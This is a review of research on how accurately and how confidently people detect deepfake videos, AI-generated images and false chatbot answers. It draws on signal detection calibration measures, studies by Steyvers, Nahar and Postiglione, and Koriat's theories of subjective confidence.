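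Elizabeth Miller and colleagues reported in 2023 that, when people judged still pictures of faces, those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. *Is this real?*, a later study of deepfake detection, lists their work among experiments in which people did no better than chance and tended to see AI faces as more real than photographs of actual people. In signal detection theory, d′ is negative if fakes look more genuine than real faces, and greater confidence can then go with lower accuracy. With a d′ of −0.3, the formula from the section on lies gives 50% accuracy for a verdict at the threshold but 35% for a very firm one, two standard deviations away. People who relied most on how real a face looked could therefore be both the most confident and the most often wrong.

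### One clip at a time or all at once

In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) asked both of Köbis and colleagues' confidence questions in a larger experiment. Their 454 unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through Reddit and Facebook, each judged ten real clips and ten deepfakes from the same large public collection. Half first read tips for spotting fakes, which changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence.

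The volunteers judged 60.7% of the clips correctly, or about 12 out of 20. Their confidence in each verdict averaged 74%, about 13 points above their actual accuracy. But when they guessed their total at the end, they underestimated it by about 10 points, with an average guess of about ten clips, or 51%.

Somoray and Miller suggest that people feel sure about the clip in front of them but think about the odds when they estimate a total. The volunteers knew that half the clips were fake, so they could work out that guessing would get them about ten right. The researchers also point out that people tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. Confidence in each clip ran from 50% to 100%, so someone who had no idea and left the slider in the middle would report 75%. The averages in the two experiments, 78% and 74%, are close to that midpoint. The average guessed total was also almost exactly at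 its midpoint, ten out of 20, so neither the average confidence nor the average guess is a very good measure of how sure people felt.

The correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem, because it depends on how people's ratings compare with each other. Somoray and Miller found that more confident volunteers were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of .22 for average confidence in single clips and .18 for the guessed total. The .22 matches the average that Jin and colleagues found across laboratory tasks. Luck would account for roughly 70% of the variation in scores on a 20-clip test like this one, and correcting for it would raise the .22 to about .4. Somoray and Miller saw no sign of a Dunning-Kruger effect.

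### Confidence in 60 verdicts

A longer test reduces the effect of luck and shows more clearly whether people doubt the verdicts they got wrong. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, had 200 Americans judge 60 videos each. They became interested in amateur footage after a US judge asked them to make a deepfake of him. AI detectors failed to recognise the fakes they made from his video.

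Half of the participants saw videos from DF40, a standard test collection of YouTube videos, mostly of well-lit people facing the camera, with fakes made by ten techniques. The other half saw videos from CharadesDF. For this collection, the researchers paid people to film themselves at home doing things like drinking from a mug or walking around a room, then used a free face-swapping program to make fakes from the recordings. Each participant saw a random selection from their collection's 500 real videos and 500 deepfakes.

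Participants were right 74.3% of the time on DF40 and 78.4% on CharadesDF. The 95 AI detectors that the researchers tested averaged 61.0% and 53.7%.

Before the test, participants rated how confident they were that they could detect deepfakes. These ratings did not predict accuracy, with rank correlations of −.015 on DF40 and .062 on CharadesDF. Luck in the test scores cannot explain this result, because each participant judged 60 videos, enough that about 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. With groups of 100, the study could have missed a weak correlation, such as the .10 that Lyons and colleagues found for news, but it would have detected a strong one. Neither familiarity with deepfakes nor having seen them before predicted accuracy.

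Participants' confidence in individual verdicts was a much better indicator of whether they were right. They gave each video one of five answers: definitely a deepfake, likely a deepfake, unsure, likely authentic or definitely authentic. Postiglione and colleagues treated "definitely" as 100% confidence, "likely" as 75% and "unsure" as 50%. On DF40, confidence averaged 87.4% for right verdicts and 73.8% for wrong ones. On CharadesDF, the averages were 90.1% and 76.7%.

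These gaps are about nine tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.88 and 0.92), compared with 0.24 and 0.10 for the AI detectors. If confidence roughly followed bell curves, people would be more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, close to judge C's 78% in the first section. But the figures pool everyone's verdicts, so part of the gap may come from differences between people.

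Participants were usually less sure than normal when they were wrong, but they did not mark most of their mistakes as "unsure". Postiglione and colleagues counted how often a rating was more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, which here means a wrong "likely" or "definitely". This happened in 19% of verdicts on DF40 and 17% on CharadesDF. Since 25.7% and 21.6% of all verdicts were wrong, about three quarters of the mistakes were "likely" or "definitely", and the rest were "unsure". The average confidence on wrong verdicts implies that roughly a quarter of all mistakes were "definitely".

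### Overconfidence or underconfidence

Postiglione and colleagues also report that participants were underconfident, apart from the least accurate quarter. That conclusion depends on how they calculated overconfidence:

**overconfidence = (confidence − 0.5) / 0.5 − accuracy**

The first part of the formula rescales confidence so that guessing counts as 0 and certainty as 1. But the formula doesn't rescale accuracy, so guessing still counts as 0.5 there. A participant who answered "unsure" to all 60 videos and was right on 30 would be perfectly calibrated, but would score −0.5, which looks like extreme underconfidence. Someone who was 75% sure every time and right 75% of the time would score −0.25.

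Participants were overconfident when confidence and accuracy were compared on their original scales. On DF40, 74.3% of their verdicts were right, and their confidence averaged 87.4% when they were right and 73.8% when they were wrong. Their overall confidence was therefore about 84%, 10 points above their accuracy. On CharadesDF, overall confidence was about 87%, 9 points above accuracy.

For DF40, the table shows the estimated accuracy for each quarter of the participants, calculated from the published scores by assuming they followed a bell curve.

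| Participants, by accuracy | Published score | Estimated accuracy | Implied confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +0.007 | 59% | 80% | 21 points |
| Second quarter | −0.079 | 70% | 81% | 11 points |
| Third quarter | −0.081 | 78% | 85% | 7 points |
| Highest quarter | −0.107 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The best judges' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, and no group was clearly underconfident. Confidence during the test rose with ability, although the ratings people gave beforehand had not. Between the lowest and highest quarters, confidence rose by only 10 points while accuracy rose by 31, so the weakest judges had the largest gap between the two. That pattern alone doesn't settle the Dunning-Kruger dispute.

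The 10-point overconfidence is uncertain because participants chose words such as "definitely" and "likely", and the researchers assigned the percentages. The published averages imply that at least about 40% of the DF40 verdicts were "definitely". If people who said "definitely" meant 90%, the overconfidence would shrink by almost half. If "likely" also meant 65%, it would nearly disappear. The gap in confidence between right and wrong verdicts would remain in either case.

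People's expected calibration error (ECE), which depends on the same percentages, was 0.128 on DF40 and 0.103 on CharadesDF, similar to the detectors' 0.102 and 0.104. The paper's Brier scores, which average the squared distance between each rating and the truth, are harder to accept. The score for DF40 is 0.053, but if 19% of ratings are at least 0.75 from the truth, those ratings alone would make it at least 0.107. The researchers may have averaged several people's ratings before calculating the score.

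### Calling a video real

Postiglione and colleagues found that people were overconfident when they called a video real and underconfident when they called it a deepfake. The underconfidence was probably slight, because expected calibration error (ECE), which counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, was only about three points larger than the average overconfidence on DF40.

When the researchers combined several people's ratings of each video, most of the serious mistakes were still deepfakes taken for real. The combined ratings were badly wrong on 27 videos across both collections, and 22 of these were deepfakes.

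In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to judge two real videos and two deepfakes of public figures and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants were right less often about the deepfakes (72%) than the real videos (79%), but their average confidence was almost identical, at 3.56 for deepfakes and 3.57 for real videos.

Chen and Goh also report a higher ECE for deepfakes (0.32) than for real videos (0.24). Both values come from only two verdicts per person, so they can look poor even when people are well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% sure of each verdict is right 75% of the time over many such tests. But in any one test they can only get none, one or both right, so their measured accuracy is 0%, 50% or 100%, and their ECE averages about 0.28. The difference between the two kinds of video is more informative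 than either number, and it mostly reflects lower accuracy on deepfakes at the same confidence.

All these experiments used equal numbers of real and fake videos, which affects how much confidence a verdict deserves. Among Chen and Goh's participants, 74% of "real" verdicts and 77% of "fake" verdicts were right. If the same people judged 1,000 videos online, ten of them deepfakes, and made errors at the same rates, they would catch seven of the deepfakes but also reject about 208 real videos. Only about 3% of their "fake" verdicts would be right, compared with more than 99% of their "real" ones. People would presumably be less suspicious outside an experiment, but someone who is overconfident about "real" verdicts in the laboratory could still be underconfident about them online.

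Outside an experiment, people may not ask themselves whether a video is fake. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from searches that ended in December 2023. When researchers asked directly whether something was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. When they asked indirectly, such as whether viewers had noticed anything in the video, detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%. A viewer who never considers that a video might be fake has no judgment to doubt, so experiments that ask for one probably make people more aware of their uncertainty than they would otherwise be. The review compares studies by accuracy but doesn't combine their results into one estimate, because their measures differed too much.

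### When fakes improve

People's sense of how well they spot deepfakes can also go out of date. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 54% of the time. Someone who correctly learned their success rate on the older images and still believes it would now be overconfident by about 17 points, even if their skill hadn't declined.

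Other estimates vary with the choice of images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also found 54% accuracy, among 165 people who judged deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures and improved little with repeated attempts. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, report 62% accuracy in an online quiz with over 12,500 participants. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), they thought 62% probably overstated people's current ability because newer generators were more realistic. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* describes a test in which more than 50,000 people recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. These results can't show how fast ability is falling, because the tests differed in much more than the age of the generator.

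Everyday experience is a poor way to notice that fakes have become harder to spot. Suppose a person sees 100 AI images, of which 40 have obvious flaws and 60 look perfect. They spot the 40 and never learn about the rest, so as far as they know, they have caught every fake. A few years later, only 10 in 100 have obvious flaws. The person spots those 10 and again knows of no misses, although they now miss 90 fakes instead of 60.

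Confidence in a single picture can become outdated in the same way, because people may keep looking for flaws that have disappeared. An expert cited in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that obvious signs such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely gone. Suppose that half of the pictures the invented person sees are AI-made and that 2% of real photographs also look flawed. When 40% of AI images had flaws, a picture without any was real about 62% of the time. With flaws in only 10%, it is real about 52% of the time. Someone who is still 62% confident that a flawless picture is real is using a rule that used to be well calibrated. Training can teach people to look for other signs, and it nearly doubled accuracy on AI faces in research described in Macdonald's *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (2026), but those signs may disappear too.

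These explanations have not been tested, because the comparison of older and newer generators measured accuracy but not confidence. Researchers could test them by showing the same people pictures from both and asking how sure they are of each verdict. If confidence falls as far as accuracy does, people are noticing that the newer fakes are harder to spot. The public may already have lowered its opinion of its general ability to spot fakes. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 12% of Americans were extremely or very confident that they could tell AI-made content from human work. About a third of Postiglione and colleagues' participants were that confident about deepfakes, but many of them described themselves as good with technology, and the question was worded differently.

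## Do people know when a chatbot's answer is false?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question has more to go on than someone watching a deepfake of a stranger, because they may know something about the subject and the answer usually comes with reasons. But the chatbot also produces the reasons, so a wrong answer often comes with a fluent argument for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer when they have little more than that argument.

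The researchers recruited 301 American adults online. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. The first two answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, including high-school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The models made their mistakes on their own, as they do in ordinary use.

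Participants in this experiment rated the chance that each answer was right, so each rating gives both their verdict and their confidence in it. Giving an answer a 30% chance of being right amounts to judging it false with 70% confidence. The same ratings can therefore be used to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's ratings with the model's confidence, a number that users never see. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. For the exam questions, the researchers defined confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability that it assigned to the word "true".

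### The gap between people and models

People's confidence was less well calibrated than the models'. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.264 for people and 0.104 for the model with GPT-3.5, and 0.291 and 0.154 with PaLM 2. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. On the exam questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. On trivia the gap almost disappeared, with an ECE of 0.165 for people and 0.141 for GPT-4o mini.

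The choice of questions may explain part of people's overconfidence on trivia. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers included far more hard questions than a random selection would contain. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who knew that it gets 85% of ordinary trivia right, and answered 85% every time, would have been rated 22 points overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on the exam questions whether or not they were selected this way.

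The second difference, the discrimination gap, was large for all three models. The researchers measured it with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.589 when judging answers from GPT-3.5, 0.602 for PaLM 2 and 0.593 for GPT-4o mini. The models' own confidence scored 0.751, 0.746 and 0.781, respectively.

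If the ratings follow bell curves, an AUC can be converted into the d′ of the earlier sections:

**d′ = √2 × z(AUC)**

Participants judging a chatbot's answers by its explanations had a d′ between 0.32 and 0.37, while the models' confidence reached about 0.9 to 1.1. The participants did somewhat better than people judging whether someone is lying (0.20), a little worse than people looking for deepfakes (0.48), and much worse than people judging headlines (1.82).

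Nobody who discerns this poorly has good reason to be very sure of a verdict. If half the answers are wrong and d′ is 0.35, the formula from the section on lies gives a 59% chance that a verdict one standard deviation from the threshold is right. For a very firm verdict, two standard deviations away, the chance is 67%. Many of the participants' confidence ratings were much higher than that.

### Length and wording

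In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and the confidence they expressed ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right. The data supported a difference in confidence between long and short explanations by a factor of 25, and between short explanations and none by a factor of more than 100. But longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data supported "no difference" by a factor of about four.

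People also gave clearly higher ratings to answers that were worded more confidently, from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure." The researchers had balanced the wording across the questions, so it was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher.

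| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

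With matched wording, people's d′ rose to between about 0.55 and 0.72, and their calibration improved for every model. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more confident or less confident, gave similar results.

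No participant used a chatbot whose wording was always matched. Over time, someone who did might learn to rely on phrases like "not sure" or stop noticing them.

The improvement also came from the model's information rather than from closer reading of its arguments. Its reasons for doubt were sometimes poor. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but when the researchers asked it to explain why it was not sure, it answered that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible because they were stuck together. A reader who followed this reasoning would have learned something false, but could still have learned from the words "not completely sure" how doubtful the answer was supposed to be.

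### Slight and gross errors

Many false AI answers are mostly true with a false detail, unlike a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which is simply wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared these partly false answers with cruder errors. They had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a slightly false one and a grossly false one to each of 54 general questions. For a question about the sun's colour seen from space, for example, the true answer was that it is white. The slightly false answer was that it is surprisingly a pale violet, and the grossly false one was that space agencies have been hiding its brilliant neon green.

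Each of 419 Americans without special training saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half of them also saw a warning beside every answer that the responses might contain inaccurate information. The warning was modelled on the one ChatGPT displayed at the time.

| Average accuracy rating | True | Slightly false | Grossly false |
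|---|---|---|---|
| Without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| With warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not those of true answers, so it did not simply make people suspicious of everything. The difference in ratings between true and slightly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and between true and grossly false answers from 1.42 to 1.70. The same warning appeared beside every answer, so readers must have identified the false ones themselves, perhaps by looking more carefully or by making more use of what they already knew.

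The warning had a small effect, and people still missed most slight errors. It raised the detection rate from 25% to 32% for slightly false answers and from 48% to 57% for grossly false ones. Nahar and colleagues describe these rates as at or below chance, or only modestly better, but this comparison with chance is doubtful on a five-point scale. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a detection, someone who chose ratings at random would detect 40% of false answers but also reject 40% of true ones. The differences in participants' ratings show that they did much better than that. They detected few slight errors mainly because they gave most answers the benefit of the doubt.

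The warning also didn't make people less willing to share false answers, although they pressed a "dislike" button for them more often. The experiment didn't measure how confident people were in their ratings, so it can't show whether they suspected they were missing errors.

### Confidence in judging slight errors

A later experiment, reported in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), did ask about confidence. Each of 560 Americans judged nine answers, this time written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Again, a third of the answers were true, a third slightly false and a third grossly false. After rating each answer's accuracy, participants rated their confidence in that rating from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident").

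One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. Members of a third group had to run a search themselves, using a ready-made query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| | True | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy rating** | | | |
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
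| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| **Confidence in the rating** | | | |
| No search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Results shown | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

People were least confident about slightly false answers, whether or not they had search results. This is the best sign in either experiment that people sense when something is wrong. Without search results, they rated slightly false answers only 0.32 points less accurate than true ones, but were 0.38 points less confident in those ratings. Some people who accepted a slight error probably did so hesitantly.

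The averages don't show whether people knew when an answer had fooled them, because Nahar and colleagues did not report confidence separately for people who accepted a false answer and people who saw through it. Low confidence on slightly false answers could come from either group, including people who noticed the false detail but did not know how to rate an answer that was otherwise correct. The middle of the scale is a reasonable rating for an answer that is partly right, and people who choose it may also report middling confidence. To find out whether people know when they have been fooled, researchers would have to compare how confident people were in their right and wrong verdicts, as Postiglione and colleagues did for deepfakes.

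Average confidence was always above the middle of the scale, but without percentages it is hard to say whether it was too high.

Search results helped people recognise false answers. The difference in ratings between true and slightly false answers roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. This was a favourable test because about 91% of the searches in both groups turned up at least one correct answer. In other research, Aslett and others found that people who searched online to check false news sometimes ended up believing it more.

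People who ran their own searches were no better at recognising false answers than people who were shown the results, but they were more confident in their ratings, significantly so for gross errors (3.90 against 3.68). They did rate true answers as more accurate, so some of their extra confidence on those answers was justified. The researchers suggest that people feel more in control when they do the searching.

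### Knowledge of the subject

The participants in these experiments were not specialists, and people who know a subject might be better at spotting errors in it. Steyvers and colleagues could check a version of this idea because participants estimated, at the end of the experiment, how many questions of the same kind they would get right in each subject. Most expected to get fewer than half right, with median estimates between 30% and 45%, depending on the subject. The researchers then compared people who expected to get more than half right with those who expected to get less.

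People who rated their own knowledge higher were hardly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers. Their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the data did not support a real difference. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was also almost the same, at 0.289 compared with 0.292. Steyvers and colleagues found no effect of self-rated knowledge for PaLM 2 either.

This result concerns what people *think* they know. When participants overruled a model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so few of them can have had much real knowledge. A physicist would presumably have seen at once that two carts stuck together must move in the same direction. The experiment can't show how much better physicists would do overall, or whether they would recognize the limits of their knowledge.

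Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine of people who do have relevant knowledge. First-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had symptoms, but the quality of the students' notes generally held up. The students could compare the drafts with the notes they had already written. Illingworth had the same advantage when he caught a made-up finding in a summary of his own paper. However, Axios doesn't mention any ratings of the students' confidence, and leaving out a detail is a different failure from stating something false.

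Knowing about AI helps people spot false answers less than knowing the subject does. Axios also reports that a book about how AI reshapes reality contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up. People who write about AI know that chatbots invent quotations, which is a reason to check every one. But they can't tell from this which ones are false, because an invented quotation can sound just like something the person would have said.

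### Self-rated ability to catch chatbot errors

Researchers have compared how good people think they are at spotting lies, false news and deepfakes with how well they actually do. None of the studies of chatbot answers described here made that comparison. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how much they knew about a subject, not how good they were at catching a chatbot's mistakes. Nahar and colleagues asked people how confident they were in individual ratings. KFF asked people about their ability to spot false health information from chatbots but did not test it.

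The search experiment gives limited evidence about how people differ. It included a short questionnaire on how much participants enjoy thinking hard about complicated problems. Those who enjoyed it more were more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer. But they were better only at recognising gross errors, so their extra confidence did not predict who would catch the slight errors that most people miss.

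As with deepfakes, users who rate themselves from experience can count only the errors they noticed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. Among these users, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure users wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

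More than half of the surveyed users who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, which would not help with a well-written answer containing one wrong date. Among users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust in chatbots. Some of those who reported a large loss of trust seem to have lost it during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, had not doubted the summaries until then, and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

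Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They could ask people to rank their ability to catch chatbot errors against other users', then have them judge many real chatbot answers and give their confidence in each judgment as a percentage. As with news and deepfakes, confidence in single judgments may well be a better guide to accuracy than general self-ratings. But people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which leaves less room for that confidence to be useful.

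### How often current models answer wrongly

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models know far more, but they still sometimes give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often this happens. Its questions cover law, health, business, software and other fields. In October 2026, the company made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

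The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did *not* get right:

**hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)**

A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time and otherwise declined or was partly right. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

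The rates differ greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rise from 50% to 59% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gives more false answers than GPT-6 Astra, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to get wrong.

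The share of a model's answers that are false matters more to a reader. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of questions each model gets right and a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. These figures and the hallucination rates allow an estimate of the share of false answers for four models, leaving aside answers that were only partly right.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | False, of answers given |
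|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% |

Of the four models, Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right but also gives the most false answers, because it rarely declines. Argon gives no full answer to about half of the questions, but when it does answer, it is nearly always right. Declining is the extreme case of matching a model's wording to its confidence, and it leaves the reader no false answer to detect. The questions are deliberately hard, so all four models should give a smaller share of false answers in everyday use.

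Axios reported in May 2026 that chatbots may be making fewer errors overall, but that the remaining ones are more convincing and harder for users to notice. The article gives no figures for how often people miss them. Such a change is plausible partly because obvious errors are the easiest for developers to find and fix. In the experiment with warnings, people who saw no warning detected 25% of slight errors and 48% of gross ones. At those rates, readers would detect about 37% of a chatbot's errors if half were gross, but only about 28% if one in ten were, even though their ability to recognise each kind had not changed.

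### When false answers are rare

The rarity of false answers matters even if they are no harder to recognise. Judge B from the first section catches 75% of false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Suppose B keeps these rates while reading 1,000 answers from chatbots of differing quality.

| Share of answers that are false | False answers caught | True answers rejected | B's "false" verdicts that are right | Accepted answers that are false |
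|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 65% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 30 of 40 | 96 of 960 | 24% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 15 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 13% | 0.6% |

B's ability to tell true answers from false ones stays the same throughout (d′ = 1.96), but the reliability of B's verdicts depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are false. When 20% are false, as with Opus 5.5 on the hard questions, B is right in 65% of "false" verdicts and 93.5% of "true" ones. When 2% are false, those figures become 13% and 99.4%, so most of B's "false" verdicts are mistaken, as they would be with rare deepfakes. If B always reports 65% confidence in a "false" verdict and 93.5% in a "true" one, B is perfectly calibrated when 20% of answers are false. When 2% are false, B is overconfident by 52 points when rejecting an answer and underconfident by 6 points when accepting one.

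For the same reason, we can't assume that the overconfidence Steyvers and colleagues found applies to current models. GPT-3.5 was right on about 52% of the exam questions that participants saw. Average overconfidence can't be larger than the expected calibration error (ECE), so people's average confidence in its answers was at most about 78%. If they gave the same ratings to a newer model that got 90% of those questions right, they would be at least 12 points underconfident, though they might trust a newer model more. People's weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is more likely to carry over, unless newer models' explanations make wrong answers easier to spot.

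With a good chatbot, B might do better to reject fewer answers. If 2% of the 1,000 answers are false, B judges 897 correctly, while judge A, who accepts everything, judges 980 correctly. If all errors count equally, B does best by rejecting only answers that look extremely suspicious. B would then catch about 3 of the 20 false answers, wrongly reject one or two true ones, and be right about 98.2% of the time. A reader can therefore be well calibrated, skilled and sensible, and still accept most of the false answers they meet.

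B's suspicions are still useful if B treats them as a reason to check. B would find 15 of the 20 errors by looking up the 113 answers that seem false, but only about two by looking up 113 answers at random. The extra checking may be worthwhile where a false answer could do serious harm, even though about seven in eight checks would find nothing wrong.

To be well calibrated, readers have to adjust their confidence to the chatbot's error rate, which they rarely know. The rate differs severalfold between leading models, changes with each new version, and depends on the question. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered 15% of one set of trivia questions wrong, and 37% of a harder selection from the same set.

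Users who estimate a chatbot's error rate from experience will usually guess too low. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are false and a reader notices a quarter of the false ones, which is about the rate at which people notice slight errors without a warning. The reader finds five errors, concludes that the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and accepts the other 95 answers, of which 15 (16%) are false.

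## Why do some false answers make people confident they are true?

Readers rarely know how often a chatbot is wrong, yet they still feel more or less sure about each answer. Koriat (2008) explains in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* that most psychologists now think people infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind, rather than by detecting that the fact is stored in memory, as an older theory held. This works well when the cue goes with the truth, but when it doesn't, people feel just as sure of a wrong answer.

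### Ease and familiarity

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy information is to take in. Schwarz (2018) notes that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process.

Repetition is one way to make a statement easier to process. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to judge whether 60 plausible statements were true and say how sure they were. Few college students would have known the answers. The same people did this three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared every time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

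People are also more confident in answers they come up with themselves when those answers come to mind easily. Koriat describes an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993), who showed people possible answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. People gave those answers faster and were more confident in them.

Detail and completeness can have a similar effect. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) describes memory experiments by Brewer, Sampaio and others in which people were confident when they could recall a whole sentence, even if it was a kind that people tend to misremember. In a related experiment, people studied sentences such as one about a hungry python that caught a mouse, and later read a version in which it *ate* the mouse. With such sentences, people were more confident when they wrongly said they had seen the new version than when they correctly said they had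 not.

False chatbot answers usually have the same cues as true ones, because a language model writes both in the same way. Both tend to be complete, specific and easy to read. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer or worded more confidently.

### The answer most people would give

Koriat began studying confidence because of a puzzling result from 1975. He asked people to guess the meanings of words in languages they didn't know, for example which of "tuun" and "luk" means "deep" and which means "shallow". They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also seemed to know which guesses were good, since they were right 54% of the time when they felt they were guessing wildly and 66% of the time when they felt surest.

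Koriat then repeated the experiment with many words that most people get wrong. On these words, people were more confident in their wrong guesses than in their right ones. He concluded that people are more confident in answers that more people would give, whether or not those answers are correct, and he calls this the consensuality principle.

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that a person choosing between two answers thinks of a few considerations, picks the answer that most of them favour, and feels surer the more the considerations agree. Different people draw on much the same considerations, so an answer that one person's thoughts consistently favour is also one that most other people choose.

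One of Koriat's questions was whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. If 70% of the considerations that come to mind favour Sydney, perhaps because it is bigger and more famous, and each person thinks of three, about 78% of people will choose Sydney. All three considerations will agree for 44% of those who choose Sydney, but for only 12.5% of those who choose Canberra. The people who wrongly choose Sydney will therefore feel surer on average. They would feel just as sure if Sydney really were the capital.

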